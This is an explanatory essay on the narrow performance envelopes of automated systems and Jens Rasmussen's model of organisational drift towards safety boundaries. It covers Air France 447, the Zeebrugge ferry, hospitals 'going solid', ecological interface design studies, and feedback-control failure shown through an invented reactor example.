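# Rasmussen's safe operating boundaries and the narrow performance range of automated systems

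## What is a performance envelope, and is the idea Rasmussen's?

A performance envelope is the set of conditions under which a system performs as its designers intended. Automated systems often do better than people inside their envelope and much worse outside it. A popular drawing shows this pattern as a tall, narrow curve for the machine and a low, wide one for the person. It is attributed to Jens Rasmussen (1926–2018), a Danish engineer known for his studies of human error in high-risk industries, but the attribution is doubtful. Rasmussen did publish a well-known model that includes a boundary, but it describes how everyday work drifts towards the limits of safe operation.

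Air France flight 447 is a standard example of a machine leaving its envelope. An autopilot can hold an airliner's altitude and heading for hours, more steadily than a pilot flying by hand. On this flight, in 2009, a problem with the airspeed indicators deprived the autopilot of a measurement it needed. As Collins relates in *Getting the right human-machine mix*, control of an aeroplane that otherwise worked well suddenly passed to the pilots. After the handover, the aeroplane crashed into the Atlantic.

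An autopilot works by feedback control, which means it measures a quantity, compares it with a target and acts on the difference. If the aircraft sinks fifty feet below its assigned altitude, the autopilot raises the nose until the aircraft is back at that altitude. Rasmussen and Goodstein (1987), in *Decision Support in Supervisory Control of High-Risk Industrial Systems*, described the job of an industrial plant's supervisor, human or computer, in the same terms, as acting to make the plant's actual state match its target state. Without a measurement it can trust, a controller can either stop or act on a false difference.

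### The flight envelope

The idea is clearest in aviation. The Flight Safety Foundation's *Safety Envelopes and Operational Limits Assumptions* (2022) draws an aircraft's flight envelope as a region on a chart of speed against altitude. The aircraft is at one point on the chart at any moment, and that point moves during the flight from take-off through cruise to landing. The region has three edges, which are the speed below which the wings stall, the top speed and the maximum altitude. An aircraft that crosses an edge is in a stall or at risk of structural damage, and the crew has only a limited chance of preventing an accident.

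The boundary is the edge of the envelope, beyond which performance is unacceptable or control is lost. The margin is the distance between the operating point and the boundary, and an excursion is a period spent outside the envelope.

Aerodynamics determines where the boundary lies, regardless of what the crew or the airline believes. The foundation therefore distinguishes the actual boundary from the limits that people assume, and illustrates the difference with an aircraft turning off a runway. Suppose the procedures set a maximum of 30 knots. On a dry surface, with an exit designed for fast turn-offs, the crew might not lose directional control until 45 knots, which leaves a margin of 15 knots. On ice, they might lose it at 20. A crew turning off at 30 knots would then be following the procedures but 10 knots past the boundary, and there may be nothing in the cockpit to show that the boundary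 has changed.

The boundary also depends on the means of control. Two aircraft can fly much closer together where air traffic controllers have surveillance of them than where they don't, so better control widens the envelope.

Makers of automated vehicles write down a system's assumed limits in advance as an operational design domain (ODD), which lists the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which they intend the system to operate. An ODD is a claim about where the envelope lies, and like the 30-knot rule, it can be wrong.

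### The two-curve picture

The drawing that bears Rasmussen's name applies this idea to automation in general, rather than to one machine. *Automation Conundrum*, an essay published on Substack, describes the drawing most fully, though it wrongly expands ODD as "optimal design domain". The horizontal axis shows operating conditions, with the best ones for the machine in the middle. The vertical axis shows performance, which combines safety, quality and productivity.

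The machine's curve is a spike. At its peak the machine does better than people can, but a short way to either side the curve drops steeply, below what an ordinary person would manage and perhaps below what the user could accept. Engineers call such a steep loss just outside the envelope "brittleness". The person's curve has a lower peak and spreads out into a plateau. People do somewhat worse as conditions worsen, but gradually enough to leave time to respond, which engineers call "graceful degradation". In one of the essay's examples, a factory robot performs the same task quickly and precisely until a part arrives slightly rotated. A worker is slower, but sees the rotated part and adjusts their grip.

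The essay reports no measurements for either curve, so the picture is best read as a hypothesis. The width of the spike and the steepness of its sides would have to be measured for each machine. The single horizontal axis also combines separate conditions, such as light, weather, road surface and the behaviour of other drivers, and a system may tolerate wide variation in one and almost none in another. Flight 447 fits the machine's curve well but the person's curve badly, because the curves suggest that a crew with a flyable aircraft would fly it less precisely than the autopilot but well enough.

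The essay concludes from this picture that tasks should be automated only where conditions will always stay within the machine's range, or where other safeguards cover the times when they do not. The Problem Solving Academy's *Making the most of automation*, a shorter piece by the consultant Michael Parent, keeps only the first half of this rule. That version seems too strict. It would rule out the airliner autopilot, one of the most successful uses of automation, because nobody can guarantee an airspeed reading on every flight. Most of the rule's practical content is in the second half, which raises the question of what takes over when conditions leave the machine's range.

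Human-factors research has a stricter rule. *To automate or not to automate* argues for a "cliff-edge" principle, under which designers hold automation back until it can take over a task completely. It argues that either the person or the machine should control a task, because any arrangement in between causes problems. This principle requires the machine to do the whole job, while the essays' test is only whether the conditions will hold. An autopilot that flies perfectly until a sensor fails and then returns the aircraft to its crew does poorly on the cliff-edge test, even if the conditions it needs almost always hold.

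### Rasmussen, and a missing source

Rasmussen wanted to be a biologist, but his father talked him into engineering for the salary and job security, as Rouse, Sheridan and Pejtersen recall in *Memorial Tributes*, a series from the US National Academy of Engineering. In 1956 he joined Risø, the Danish atomic research establishment that later became Risø National Laboratory. From 1962 to 1987 he ran its Electronics Department, which supplied control equipment for other departments' experiments. He also organised a research group on human error that began by having control-room operators think aloud as they made decisions.

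In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), Rasmussen recounts that his group began with the design of control and safety systems for hazardous process plants. When the group compared its results with accident records, it found that the problems lay largely in the interaction between operators and equipment. It therefore took up psychology and display design, then studied the managers who set the operators' working conditions, and eventually turned to law and regulation.

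Kant (2016), in *The Human as a System Component in Nuclear Installations*, explains why Rasmussen, an electronics engineer, took an interest in operators. A designer may not be able to work through every combination of rare faults, and extra equipment for the very rare ones may cost too much, but a person on site can improvise. However, a 1976 Risø report that Rasmussen co-wrote called the human element "the imp of the system", because human inventiveness makes the effects of human errors impossible to predict.

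There is little evidence that Rasmussen drew the two curves, although a man with these interests could easily have done so. *Automation Conundrum* credits him with both the idea and the name but gives no reference. The Problem Solving Academy captions the graph as Rasmussen's drawing, also without a reference. The two texts share whole sentences, so they are not independent evidence. Paradies (2020), in *Automation and Human Error*, an article from the accident-investigation training firm TapRooT, uses a different name, "Jens Rasmussen's Automation Variables Model", but does not describe the model or say where Rasmussen published it.

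A limited search found no primary source for the drawing or for either name. The tribute by Rouse and colleagues lists Rasmussen's main models and doesn't mention an automation conundrum, but this is weak evidence against the attribution because the list also omits his 1997 boundary model. In *Jens Rasmussen (1926-2018)*, Paradies (2018) recalls that Rasmussen reviewed some of Paradies's early ideas on finding the root causes of accidents. A sketch could have passed from a lecture or conversation into training material without being published, though this is an undocumented guess.

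The name "automation conundrum" has a better-documented source in *From Here to Autonomy* (2017), by the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley. She argues instead that the more reliable the automation is, the less able its human overseers are to take over when needed. A graph of her claim would show the amount and reliability of automation on the horizontal axis, rather than operating conditions.

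The idea behind the machine's curve has other possible sources. The Problem Solving Academy's *The Paradox of Automation* quotes the design researcher Donald Norman as saying that automation usually does a task as well as people or better, but "tends to give up" when the task becomes too complex. In *The "Problem" of Automation*, Norman (1989) had already written that automated operations run appropriately under normal conditions, and he blamed the trouble on poor feedback to the people in charge. It seems fairest to treat the two curves as a popular drawing of unknown origin.

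### What Rasmussen did publish

Several of Rasmussen's papers support parts of the idea. The earliest, Rasmussen (1969), *Man-machine communication in the light of accident record*, opens with the warning that the designer of an automatic control system "cannot possibly foresee and analyse all relevant operational conditions of the plant". He reviewed 29 serious accidents at nuclear installations, reported between 1959 and 1965. Most began during non-routine work such as first start-up, experiments or maintenance. Only about five began in conditions that had become routine, and technical failures set off all of those. The paper doesn't give operating hours or accident rates, but if plants spend most of their time in routine operation, the difference in risk between non-routine and routine work is larger than these counts suggest.

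The same review gives much less support to the human plateau. Rasmussen judged that in nearly all the cases the operators could have made the right decision if they had known the state of the plant. Their main difficulty was working out what conditions they were operating under in a non-routine situation. The 29 accidents cannot be used to estimate how well operators perform overall, because he deliberately concentrated on cases in which they failed to correct a problem, and successful corrections seldom lead to accident reports. The accidents do show that human performance can drop badly outside routine conditions.

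By the 1980s the division of labour in the picture was ordinary engineering practice. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, already called leaving the operator in charge of abnormal conditions the "classic" approach. Rasmussen and Goodstein explained that the designer cannot foresee the right response to every disturbance, and so needs a representative on site who in effect finishes the design for each situation. But they did not leave every rare event to the operator. Some emergencies develop so fast, or threaten such serious consequences, that the designer has to analyse them beforehand and automate the response. The operators then keep the plant running "within the envelope of the automatic protection".

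Vicente and Rasmussen (1992), in *Ecological Interface Design*, turned this into a classification of events by how new they are to operators and to designers. It is the nearest thing in Rasmussen's published work to the horizontal axis of the drawing. Familiar events happen often, and operators have the skill to deal with them. Unfamiliar but anticipated events are rare, so operators have little experience of them, but designers have provided procedures, decision aids or automatic controllers for them. Unanticipated events are new to both groups, and operators have to improvise.

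Even careful designers cannot anticipate every event. Vicente and Rasmussen, citing the task force that studied the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, point out that designers work from representative scenarios that they judge likely and serious enough to consider.

The classification suggests why the machine's curve has steep sides in the two-curve picture. Automatic controllers are among the provisions for anticipated events, and nobody has built in a solution for events beyond those. The classification supports no further conclusion, because it sorts events by who foresaw them and does not assign a level of performance to machine or person. Vicente and Rasmussen also drew it up to design displays that would help operators improvise, and they hardly address what to automate. Scholars who apply Rasmussen to automation today tend to start from a different part of his work.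 *Framing Automation and Human Error*, for instance, classifies automation failures using his distinction between skilled routine, rule-following and reasoning from knowledge.

Vicente and Rasmussen went further and called unanticipated events the major cause of life-threatening accidents. One of the reviews they relied on covered 29 nuclear cases, evidently the 1969 set. But according to the original paper, somebody had not followed a prescribed procedure in about a third of those cases. The procedure existed because a designer had foreseen the danger, so a good part of the cases involved anticipated events for which the provision failed in use.

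Those cases lead to the other idea associated with Rasmussen, which is drift. A procedure that guards against a rare danger is a nuisance on ordinary days, and Rasmussen expected operators to "improve" it during normal work, "at the expense of safety margin". His 1997 paper made this drift, under pressure to raise output and save effort, into a general model of how organisations move towards accidents. Drift is separate from the shape of the machine's curve, and either can occur without the other. On the icy runway exit, the shape of the curve describes how suddenly an aircraft loses its steering above 20 knots, while drift would be a change in crews' habits from turning off at 12 knots to turning off at 19.

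## How does Rasmussen's model of safe boundaries work?

In Rasmussen's 1997 model of drift, a major accident usually follows a long series of small decisions that each looked reasonable to the person who made it. The model describes systems as migrating towards accidents, whereas most engineers think of the systems they build as static. *Advancing a sociotechnical systems approach to workplace safety* counts this theory as one of Rasmussen's two important contributions, along with an engineering model that covered the social system as well as the machinery.

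### The diagram, step by step

The model starts from the choices that any job leaves to the worker. Even someone with a strict target and a written procedure decides when to act, what to check and which task to do first. Rasmussen called the room for such choices the work space. He argued that nobody follows instructions exactly in practice, because the people who write them cannot foresee local conditions and often consider one task in isolation, while the worker has several to do. He noted that civil servants can strike simply by following the rules exactly.

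Three boundaries enclose the work space. The organisation can no longer cover its costs at the boundary of economic failure, and its staff can no longer keep up at the boundary of unacceptable workload. The third is the boundary of functionally acceptable performance, or safety boundary, beyond which people may lose control of the process. Crossing it does not always cause harm, but Rasmussen wrote that an error or accident may occur if the crossing is irreversible.

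Two pressures, which Rasmussen called gradients, act on the people working within the boundaries. Managers push for efficiency, which moves work away from economic failure. Workers look for easier ways to do the job, which moves work away from overload. Together, these pressures move practice towards the safety boundary unless something pushes back, even though nobody is trying to reach it.

The movement is irregular because people vary how they work as staffing, equipment and weather change from day to day. Rasmussen compared this variation to the "Brownian movements" of gas molecules. People also discover the gradients through this variation. For example, someone short of time skips a check, finds that the job took ten minutes less and nothing went wrong, and skips it again the next day.

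Safety campaigns can create a "counter gradient" that pushes people back from the safety boundary. People rarely know exactly where that boundary lies, so they work to a perceived boundary some distance inside it. Rasmussen called this distance the error margin.

The diagram has no scales or units. Rasmussen took its style of explanation from thermodynamics, which predicts how a gas behaves from the conditions around it, without following each molecule. He wanted to predict how work practices would change in a particular kind of workplace from its boundaries and pressures, without cataloguing every act and error.

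### Layered defences and the Zeebrugge ferry

Drift is hard to notice in hazardous systems because their designers rely on defence in depth, which means several separate protections, so that no single failure causes a disaster. Rasmussen pointed out that when somebody lets one protection lapse, the others still hold, so the lapse saves time or money immediately and has no visible ill effect. He therefore expected such defences to wear away systematically wherever cost pressure dominates.

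Layers of protection also make the boundary harder to locate, because how far one person can safely go depends on whether other people have kept up their own layers. A sailor who skips a check does little harm as long as an officer checks again. If the officer has stopped checking, the boundary has moved, and the sailor may have no way of knowing.

Rasmussen's example was the car ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, which capsized just outside the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987 after sailing with its bow doors open. His diagram of the causes combines decisions about the vessel's design, the harbours, the cargo, the passengers, the schedule and the running of the ship. The ship was less stable because a shipyard had added heavy equipment, lorries were overloaded and there were too many passengers. Other decisions affected how the crew docked and departed. The company had transferred the ship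 to Zeebrugge, where the berth differed from the one at Calais, and operations managers were pressing to save time. Each decision-maker was trying to run one part of the business cheaply. An analyst could easily diagram how these decisions combined after the accident, but someone working in one department was unlikely to see it beforehand.

Once the defences have worn down, an ordinary variation in someone's behaviour is enough to release the accident. Rasmussen argued that if an extra safety measure had removed that "root cause", another cause would very likely have released the accident at some other time. He was sceptical of root causes in general. Everyone departs from the written rules, so investigators can easily find someone who broke one. This helps explain why accident reviews name human error as a determining factor in 70–80% of cases, by his figures. How far back investigators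 search for causes depends on whether they want to understand behaviour, punish it or improve the system.

This argument is weaker when fixing a root cause restores a lost defence. A light on the bridge that shows whether the bow doors are shut deals with one cause, but it also lets the captain see a safety boundary before every departure. Rasmussen's point applies best to measures that only address the final act, such as replacing or retraining the sailor who should have shut the doors.

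### A numerical illustration

Rasmussen gave no equations, but his combination of a steady push and random movement corresponds to Brownian motion with drift, a standard process in probability theory. The numbers below are invented to show how such a process behaves.

Suppose a team's practice is a distance *m* = 10 from the safety boundary. Each week, pressure moves it *v* = 0.1 closer, and ordinary variation moves it in either direction by a random amount with a standard deviation of *s* = 1. In a typical week, the random movement is about ten times the size of the drift. If the movement is continuous, the practice takes an average of *m*/*v* = 100 weeks to reach the boundary. The standard deviation of that time is √(*ms*²/*v*³), also 100 weeks.

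Because the spread is as large as the mean, one team's history is very misleading. Among many identical teams under identical pressure, about one in eight would cross the boundary within six months, and about one in nine would still be inside it after 200 weeks. An observer comparing these two groups would probably credit the survivors with better management, although they were only luckier.

| Weekly drift | Mean time to the boundary | Time by which half the teams have crossed | Chance of ever crossing |
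|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 towards the boundary | 100 weeks | 68 weeks | 100% |
| 0.05 towards the boundary | 200 weeks | 103 weeks | 100% |
| None | Infinite | 220 weeks | 100% |
| 0.1 away from the boundary | No mean, as most teams never cross | Never | 13.5% |

Halving the drift doubles the mean time to cross the boundary, but the time by which half the teams have crossed rises by only about 50%, because a few teams that last very long pull up the mean. Even with no drift, random variation eventually carries every team across. Crossing stops being certain only when there is a lasting push away from the boundary. With the drift reversed, the chance of ever crossing is exp(−2*mv*/*s*²), which here is exp(−2), or about 13.5%.

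In the illustration, the boundary is fixed and the pressure is constant. A simulation published in 2021 relaxed such assumptions using system dynamics, a method that traces how quantities change when they feed back on one another. Pressure for better performance could shift what the simulated organisation accepted as safe, and the organisation could end up running at very high risk. The simulation reproduced the behaviour that Rasmussen and others had described, which is evidence that the parts of his theory fit together. However, the modellers built the simulation from that theory, so the agreement does not test it independently.

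### Three remedies, and why a wider margin can disappoint

Rasmussen considered three ways of keeping work inside the safety boundary, namely widening the margin, campaigning for safety and making the boundary visible.

Engineers usually respond by widening the margin. In the illustration, doubling the margin to 20 doubles the mean time to the boundary, provided that nobody changes how they work, but Rasmussen expected that people would. He cited traffic studies in which drivers compensated for anti-lock brakes, and similar compensation after separate bicycle paths were introduced. Traffic psychologists had explained such findings by "risk homeostasis", the theory that people adjust their behaviour to keep the risk they perceive at a steady level. Rasmussen thought that drivers respond to how the car handles, rather than to an abstract quantity of risk, and so tend to settle close to the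 point where they would lose control.

Rasmussen did not estimate how much of a wider safety margin people use up by adapting to it. His examples also come from settings where the person taking the risk benefits immediately. Adaptation may be slower in a plant where someone else benefits, though his cost gradient suggests that managers would eventually seek that benefit.

If people do adapt, safety depends largely on what happens just past the boundary. Rasmussen called the region in which a person can still correct a mistake the recovery zone, and he warned that an "improvement" could reduce safety if it made this zone narrower or the loss of control more abrupt. Suppose a car starts to slide in a certain bend at 50 km/h, but the driver can still recover at speeds up to 60. With new tyres, the car starts to slide at 70, but the driver can recover only up to 72. A driver who used to take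 the bend just below 50 now takes it just below 70. Mistakenly exceeding the sliding speed by 5 km/h, which was recoverable on the old tyres, now causes a crash. The danger is greatest with equipment that hides how close it is to a limit, as automatic controllers often do.

Safety campaigns push behaviour away from the boundary without changing the equipment. Rasmussen accepted that they could maintain the margin, but only for as long as they continued, because the pressures of the work never stop. The 13.5% in the last row of the table likewise holds only if the push away from the boundary is permanent. Rasmussen added that such methods had already brought industrial safety to a high level, and that significant further gains would probably require attention to what shapes behaviour in each kind of work.

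Rasmussen thought the most promising approach was to identify the boundaries, make them visible to the people at work and give those people the chance to learn to cope near them. He expected this to improve efficiency as well. Working close to a known boundary may be safer than requiring an excessive margin, which is likely to erode unpredictably under pressure.

### Tests of visible boundaries

Researchers have tested the idea of visible boundaries most directly through ecological interface design, the approach to control-room displays that Rasmussen developed with Kim Vicente. Their paper *The Ecology of Human-Machine Systems II* explains that complex plants need special displays because the properties that matter most to a plant's goals are invisible to the unaided eye, unlike the edge of the road, which a driver can see.

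A conventional "mimic" display is a diagram of pumps, pipes and valves with a reading beside each. To tell whether a tank's inflow matches its outflow, the operator has to combine several readings mentally. An ecological display can show the balance directly, for instance as a line that slopes when inflow and outflow differ. In *On Applying the Skills, Rules, Knowledge Framework to Interface Design*, Rasmussen and Vicente wanted displays to support reasoning from first principles when a task required it, without forcing operators to reason that way when skill or a familiar rule was enough.

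*Supporting knowledge-based behavior through ecological interface design* reports an early laboratory test using DURESS, a simulated water-heating process with two reservoirs. It compares a display that showed only physical variables with one that also showed how those variables relate to the system's functions and purposes. Novices and people with theoretical expertise in thermal-hydraulics watched the system behave normally, develop a fault or change at random, then diagnosed the event and recalled the system's state. The random events were a control, because experts generally remember meaningful patterns better than novices but lose much of that advantage when the patterns are meaningless. Overall, the display that included functions and purposes supported problem solving better. The tasks tested diagnosis and memory, but a person who understands a fault may still be unable to keep the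 process within its limits.

Lau, Jamieson and colleagues (2008), in *Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design*, ran a much more realistic test. They put six licensed crews from a nuclear plant in a full simulator of an identical 1,200-megawatt reactor. Each crew worked with three kinds of display: computerised versions of the plant's original wall panels, an improved version with some added graphics and trend lines, and ecological displays. Crews could resolve three of the six scenarios by using plant procedures, but had to work out a response to the other three. The researchers divided each scenario into a detection phase, before the first alarm, and a mitigation phase after it. Process experts had defined good performance beforehand, and one of them watched the crews and scored each item from 0 to 3.

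The researchers had predicted that the ecological displays would help most in scenarios without a procedure. They found a marked advantage over the mimic-based displays when operators were monitoring for unanticipated events, but no difference in other tasks. The ecological displays seem to have helped operators notice an unfamiliar problem early, but did not measurably improve how they handled it after the alarm. Six crews are too few to rule out a modest benefit at that later stage. The ecological displays also covered only the turbine side of the plant, so the scores are for one operator in each crew.

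In a full simulator study with licensed nuclear operators, Burns, Jamieson and colleagues measured situation awareness, meaning how well operators understood the state of the plant. Ecological displays did better than traditional ones in scenarios the plant's designers had not planned for, but showed no advantage where procedures were available. This fits the purpose of such displays, since a good procedure already specifies what the operator should do.

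Rasmussen also wanted people to learn to cope at the boundary, but the evidence on learning is less encouraging. In *Effects of an Ecological Interface on Flight Training Effectiveness*, Deerenberg, van Paassen and colleagues (2017) taught novice pilots to control the flight path and speed of a simulated aircraft. Those with an ecological display started out better than a control group and flew more consistently, with no increase in workload, but by the end of training the two groups' performance did not differ significantly. The display may have helped the novices learn sooner without making them better pilots.

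None of these experiments tested whether a visible boundary stops drift. They studied individuals and crews doing short simulated tasks, whereas drift is a slow change in an organisation's habits under commercial pressure. A company can cut back on maintenance even if its turbine operators have excellent displays.

### Going solid

*Going solid* (Cook and Rasmussen, 2005) applied the model to hospitals and added an account of how far and how suddenly a system can move, which the 1997 diagram lacked. The title is nuclear industry slang for a steam boiler filling completely with water. The boiler is manageable while it contains both steam and water, but once it is full of water, its behaviour changes abruptly and it becomes hard to control.

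A hospital usually has a similar cushion. If intensive care is full, a patient can wait in the recovery room, so a surge in one unit has little effect elsewhere. This is no longer possible when every unit is full. Cook and Rasmussen describe a surgical team that was finishing an operation but could not move the patient to the recovery room, which was full. A patient there was waiting for an intensive-care bed. The patient in that bed was well enough for an ordinary ward, but the ward bed was occupied by a man who was ready to go home and was waiting for a relative to collect him. The surgical team was therefore waiting for the relative too. The hospital remained full for about five weeks.

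Being this full can help a hospital's finances by spreading fixed costs over more patients. It also gives staff reasons to hide spare capacity. They may claim an empty bed is still being cleaned, or keep a recovered patient in intensive care to hold the bed for someone whose surgery is due. This protects their own unit and helps keep the whole hospital full.

Cook and Rasmussen put a "marginal boundary" inside the safety boundary to mark the limit of what the organisation considers acceptable. Staff call it a near miss when work crosses the marginal boundary but not the safety boundary. A publicised accident usually moves the marginal boundary inwards in a single step. During long quiet periods it tends to move gradually outwards, because each harmless crossing makes the old limit look too cautious. An organisation can therefore lose its safety margin while keeping to what it considers acceptable.

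Cook and Rasmussen represented going solid as an abrupt increase in the size of the system's movements. In the numerical illustration with the drift reversed, doubling the weekly variation raises a team's chance of ever crossing the boundary from 13.5% to about 61%, even though the margin and the drift are unchanged. Cook and Rasmussen observed that safety work concentrated on pressures and boundaries, and that hardly anyone was trying to reduce the size of the movements or track where a system currently stood. They also doubted that information technology would simply make hospitals safer. It might push the safety boundary outwards, but the marginal boundary could gradually follow, and closer links between units could enlarge the movements.

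Cook and Rasmussen's evidence consists of cases, which clearly show how one delay can spread through a full hospital. The cases do not establish how many more patients are harmed when a hospital goes solid, and Cook and Rasmussen called for measures that could capture this.

### Woods's envelope with many edges

The safety researcher David Woods also writes about boundaries, but his model differs from Rasmussen's, and people easily confuse the two. *Transgressing the boundaries*, a blog essay comparing the models, suggests that Woods took his idea from the aircraft flight envelope. His "competence envelope" is the range of inputs and conditions that a system can handle. Like a flight envelope, it has many edges, and crossing any one of them can cause an accident. An automated system's performance envelope is the same kind of idea as Woods's competence envelope.

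Rasmussen's work space describes the choices of the people in a system, and only one of its boundaries directly concerns accidents. According to the essay, natural pressures keep work away from the economic and workload boundaries, which explains why the diagram shows danger in only one direction. The essay's claim that work generally never reaches those two boundaries is too strong as a general rule, since companies do go bankrupt and workers do become exhausted.

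The two models also differ on the effect of commercial pressure, which moves work towards the safety boundary in Rasmussen's model and makes the system more brittle at its edges in Woods's. Both can happen together, as in Cook and Rasmussen's hospital example. Pressure for efficiency filled the beds and brought the hospital closer to its limits. It also removed the slack that would have softened the effect of a late discharge.

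Woods's remedy is graceful extensibility, the ability of a system to expand its envelope as it approaches an edge. A hospital might do this by opening a closed ward and calling in extra staff before the last bed is full. This goes further than graceful degradation, which leaves the envelope where it was. On most days, though, the managers in Rasmussen's model would see the closed ward and the on-call staff as waste.

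### Finding the boundary before an accident

A common objection to Rasmussen's model is that people learn where the boundary was only after they have crossed it. Cook and Rasmussen largely conceded this, writing that only accidents give unambiguous information about its position. In *Sailing Too Close to the Wind*, healthcare researchers make the related observation that early warning signals always seem to turn up after a major accident. Reports of thin staffing, failing equipment or skipped procedures may look like clear warnings in hindsight, but organisations that never have an accident presumably accumulate such reports too, and investigators have less reason to read them.

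*Introducing the Extended Safety Fractal* treats it as long accepted that measures based on bad outcomes, such as counts of accidents and injuries, cannot capture the true state of a changing system. It describes finding good leading indicators, which would give warning in advance, as a continuing challenge. *Toward Operationalizing Rasmussen* (Krasnovsky, 2026) identifies two further difficulties in software. Many useful signals are shares of a total, such as the fraction of effort that goes into maintenance, so one share can fall merely because another has risen, and standard monitoring can confuse a harmless trade-off with growing risk. The software's components also change so often that a monitoring scheme may be out of date before the rare event it was meant to catch happens.

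Even perfect measurement might not reveal the drift before the team reaches the boundary. In the numerical illustration, a year of drift adds up to 5.2 units, while the random movement over the same year has a standard deviation of about 7.2. Someone recording the team's exact position every week would need roughly 400 weeks to distinguish the drift from chance with reasonable confidence, but the team reaches the boundary after 100 weeks on average. Real drift may be less noisy, but a manager who waits for a clear trend could easily wait too long.

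Rasmussen partly answered this objection. For tightly coupled plants with several technical defences, such as nuclear and chemical plants, engineers can work out the preconditions of safe operation in advance. Managers can then check whether each defence is still in place without waiting for an accident or estimating a trend. He acknowledged that for less structured work, finding the boundaries was "still a research issue". The objection is therefore strongest where safety depends on informal habits spread across many departments, as in the case of the Zeebrugge ferry.

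The model can also seem impossible to refute, because it can explain any outcome. If an organisation has an accident, it had drifted to the boundary. If it has none, it has not reached the boundary yet or some counter-pressure is holding it back. Rasmussen's own evidence does little to answer this objection, because he relied on court reports from accidents including Bhopal, Flixborough, Zeebrugge and Chernobyl, and did not compare them with organisations that faced similar pressure without a disaster. Computer models can have the same weakness. *Modelling and simulation of complex sociotechnical systems* lists seven earlier simulation models for safety, one of which reconstructs the conditions behind the 1992 Westray mine explosion in Canada. A model that starts from a known explosion can show how pressure might have led to it, but not how often the same pressure leads to no accident.

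However, Rasmussen did make a falsifiable claim. He wrote that these accidents came from systematic migration under cost pressure, not from "a coincidence of independent failures". The two explanations can be tested before any accident happens. If he was right, repeated inspections of similar plants should find several defences deteriorating together, and faster where financial pressure is greater. If failures are independent, a plant that has let its alarm tests lapse should be no more likely than others to have fallen behind on valve maintenance.

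## Why does automated control fail so sharply at the edge?

Rasmussen's model explains why work moves towards a safety boundary, but how suddenly control fails there depends on the machinery. Every controller can correct disturbances only up to a certain size, and some processes amplify any error that remains. In such a process, a disturbance just over the limit can cause a complete loss of control instead of a full recovery.

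### A reactor that recovers at 89 °C and runs away at 91 °C

Take an invented chemical reactor whose reaction gives off heat and speeds up as it warms. It runs at 80 °C, where it produces 500 kW, and its heat output doubles with every 10 °C:

*H*(*T*) = 500 × 2^((*T* − 80)/10) kW

A controller adjusts a valve that admits cooling water. With the valve fully open, the water removes 1,000 kW of heat. In a real reactor this maximum would rise somewhat with temperature, but here it stays constant for simplicity.

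At 90 °C, the edge of the envelope, the reactor produces 1,000 kW of heat, the most the cooling can remove. At 89 °C it produces about 933 kW, so full cooling lowers the temperature, and the heat output falls with it. At 91 °C it produces about 1,072 kW. The surplus of 72 kW warms the reactor further, so it produces still more heat and runs away.

The runaway starts slowly. Suppose the reactor's contents need 10,000 kJ to warm by 1 °C, as about 2.4 tonnes of water would. From 91 °C, with the valve fully open, the temperature rises about half a degree in the first minute and reaches 95 °C after three and a half minutes. It reaches 120 °C less than three minutes later.

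The outcome can depend on a few seconds. If the cooling pump stops while the reactor is at 80 °C, the temperature reaches 87.8 °C after two minutes and 90.6 °C after two and a half. Restarting the pump after two minutes saves the reactor, but restarting it after two and a half does not.

Chemists analyse real reactions with a similar balance. *The Semenov Model* (Binous and Higgins, 2012) describes a standard model of thermal ignition that finds a mixture's steady temperature by setting the heat it produces equal to the heat it loses.

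Limited cooling alone does not make the edge steep. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) gives the example of a heater too weak to keep a room at the desired temperature during a blizzard. Suppose the heater supplies at most 5 kW, and the room loses 0.2 kW for each degree of difference between inside and outside. The heater can hold the room at 20 °C until the outside temperature falls to −5 °C. At −6 °C, the room settles at 19 °C, and at −10 °C it settles at 15 °C. A colder room loses less heat, which limits the error. Engineers call such a process self-regulating, and its performance degrades gracefully even though the heater, like the reactor's valve, has reached its limit.

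### How a controller leaves its range

Åström and Murray (2020), in *Feedback Systems*, describe the most common type of industrial controller, which adds up to three terms. The proportional term depends on the present error, the integral term on the accumulated past error, and the derivative term on how fast the error is changing:

*u* = *k*ₚ*e* + *k*ᵢ∫*e dt* + *k*_d *de*/*dt*

Here *e* is the error, *u* is the command to the valve or motor, and the *k*s are gains that an engineer has to choose. Åström and Murray cite a survey of more than eleven thousand controllers in refining, chemicals and paper-making, in which 97% of the regulatory controllers were of this type.

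Engineers choose the gains based on how the process behaves near its normal operating point. In a bump test, for example, they move the valve by a small step and record how far and how quickly the temperature changes, and after what delay. A higher gain corrects errors more strongly but can overcorrect. For one process in Åström and Murray's book, raising the proportional gain from 1 to 5 cuts the lasting error from 50% to 17%, but the system becomes unstable at a gain of 8.

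In the reactor at 80 °C, each extra degree adds about 35 kW of heat. The controller therefore has to add more than 35 kW of cooling per degree, or the error will grow. If its temperature reading is a minute old, it also has to stay below about 240 kW per degree. Above this limit, it keeps responding to an error that has since changed, and the temperature swings more and more widely. A gain of 100 kW per degree is comfortably between the two limits.

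This gain can become wrong if the process starts to respond differently to temperature. Suppose the owner installs a larger cooler and raises the operating temperature to 96 °C to speed up production. Each extra degree now adds about 105 kW of heat, so a controller with a gain of 100 kW per degree cannot hold the temperature steady, even though the cooler has capacity to spare. A more active catalyst could have the same effect at 80 °C.

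A faulty sensor can mislead a well-tuned controller. If the thermometer reads 5 °C too low, the integral term adjusts the valve until the reading is 80 °C and the real temperature is 85 °C, which uses up half the margin. If the thermometer sticks at 80 °C, the controller receives no error signal and doesn't move the valve. A real rise of 0.1 °C can then grow to 10 °C in about 21 minutes while the display still shows 80 °C. By contrast, the autopilot on flight 447 handed over control when it lost its airspeed data.

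An actuator, such as a valve or motor, is saturated when it is at its limit. Åström and Murray explain that saturation breaks the feedback loop, because the actuator stays at its limit whatever the process does. With a proportional gain of 100 kW per degree, the reactor's valve is fully open by 85 °C. Between 85 and 90 °C the controller can't increase the cooling any further, and the reactor recovers only because full cooling still exceeds the heat output.

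Saturation also causes integral windup, in which the integral term keeps accumulating error that the actuator cannot correct. Åström and Murray illustrate this with a simulated car on cruise control that meets a hill so steep that the throttle saturates. The car's speed stays below the target, so the integral term keeps growing. About 20 seconds after the hill begins, the car is back at its target speed, but the accumulated term holds the throttle fully open. The car overshoots and takes roughly another 15 seconds to settle.

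Windup could destroy the reactor during an ordinary start-up. While the reactor warms from cold, the cooling valve is shut and the integral term accumulates a large "too cold" error. This error can keep the valve shut after the temperature has passed 80 °C. If the valve stays shut for 2.4 minutes beyond that point, the reactor reaches 90 °C even though the thermometer, valve and pump all work.

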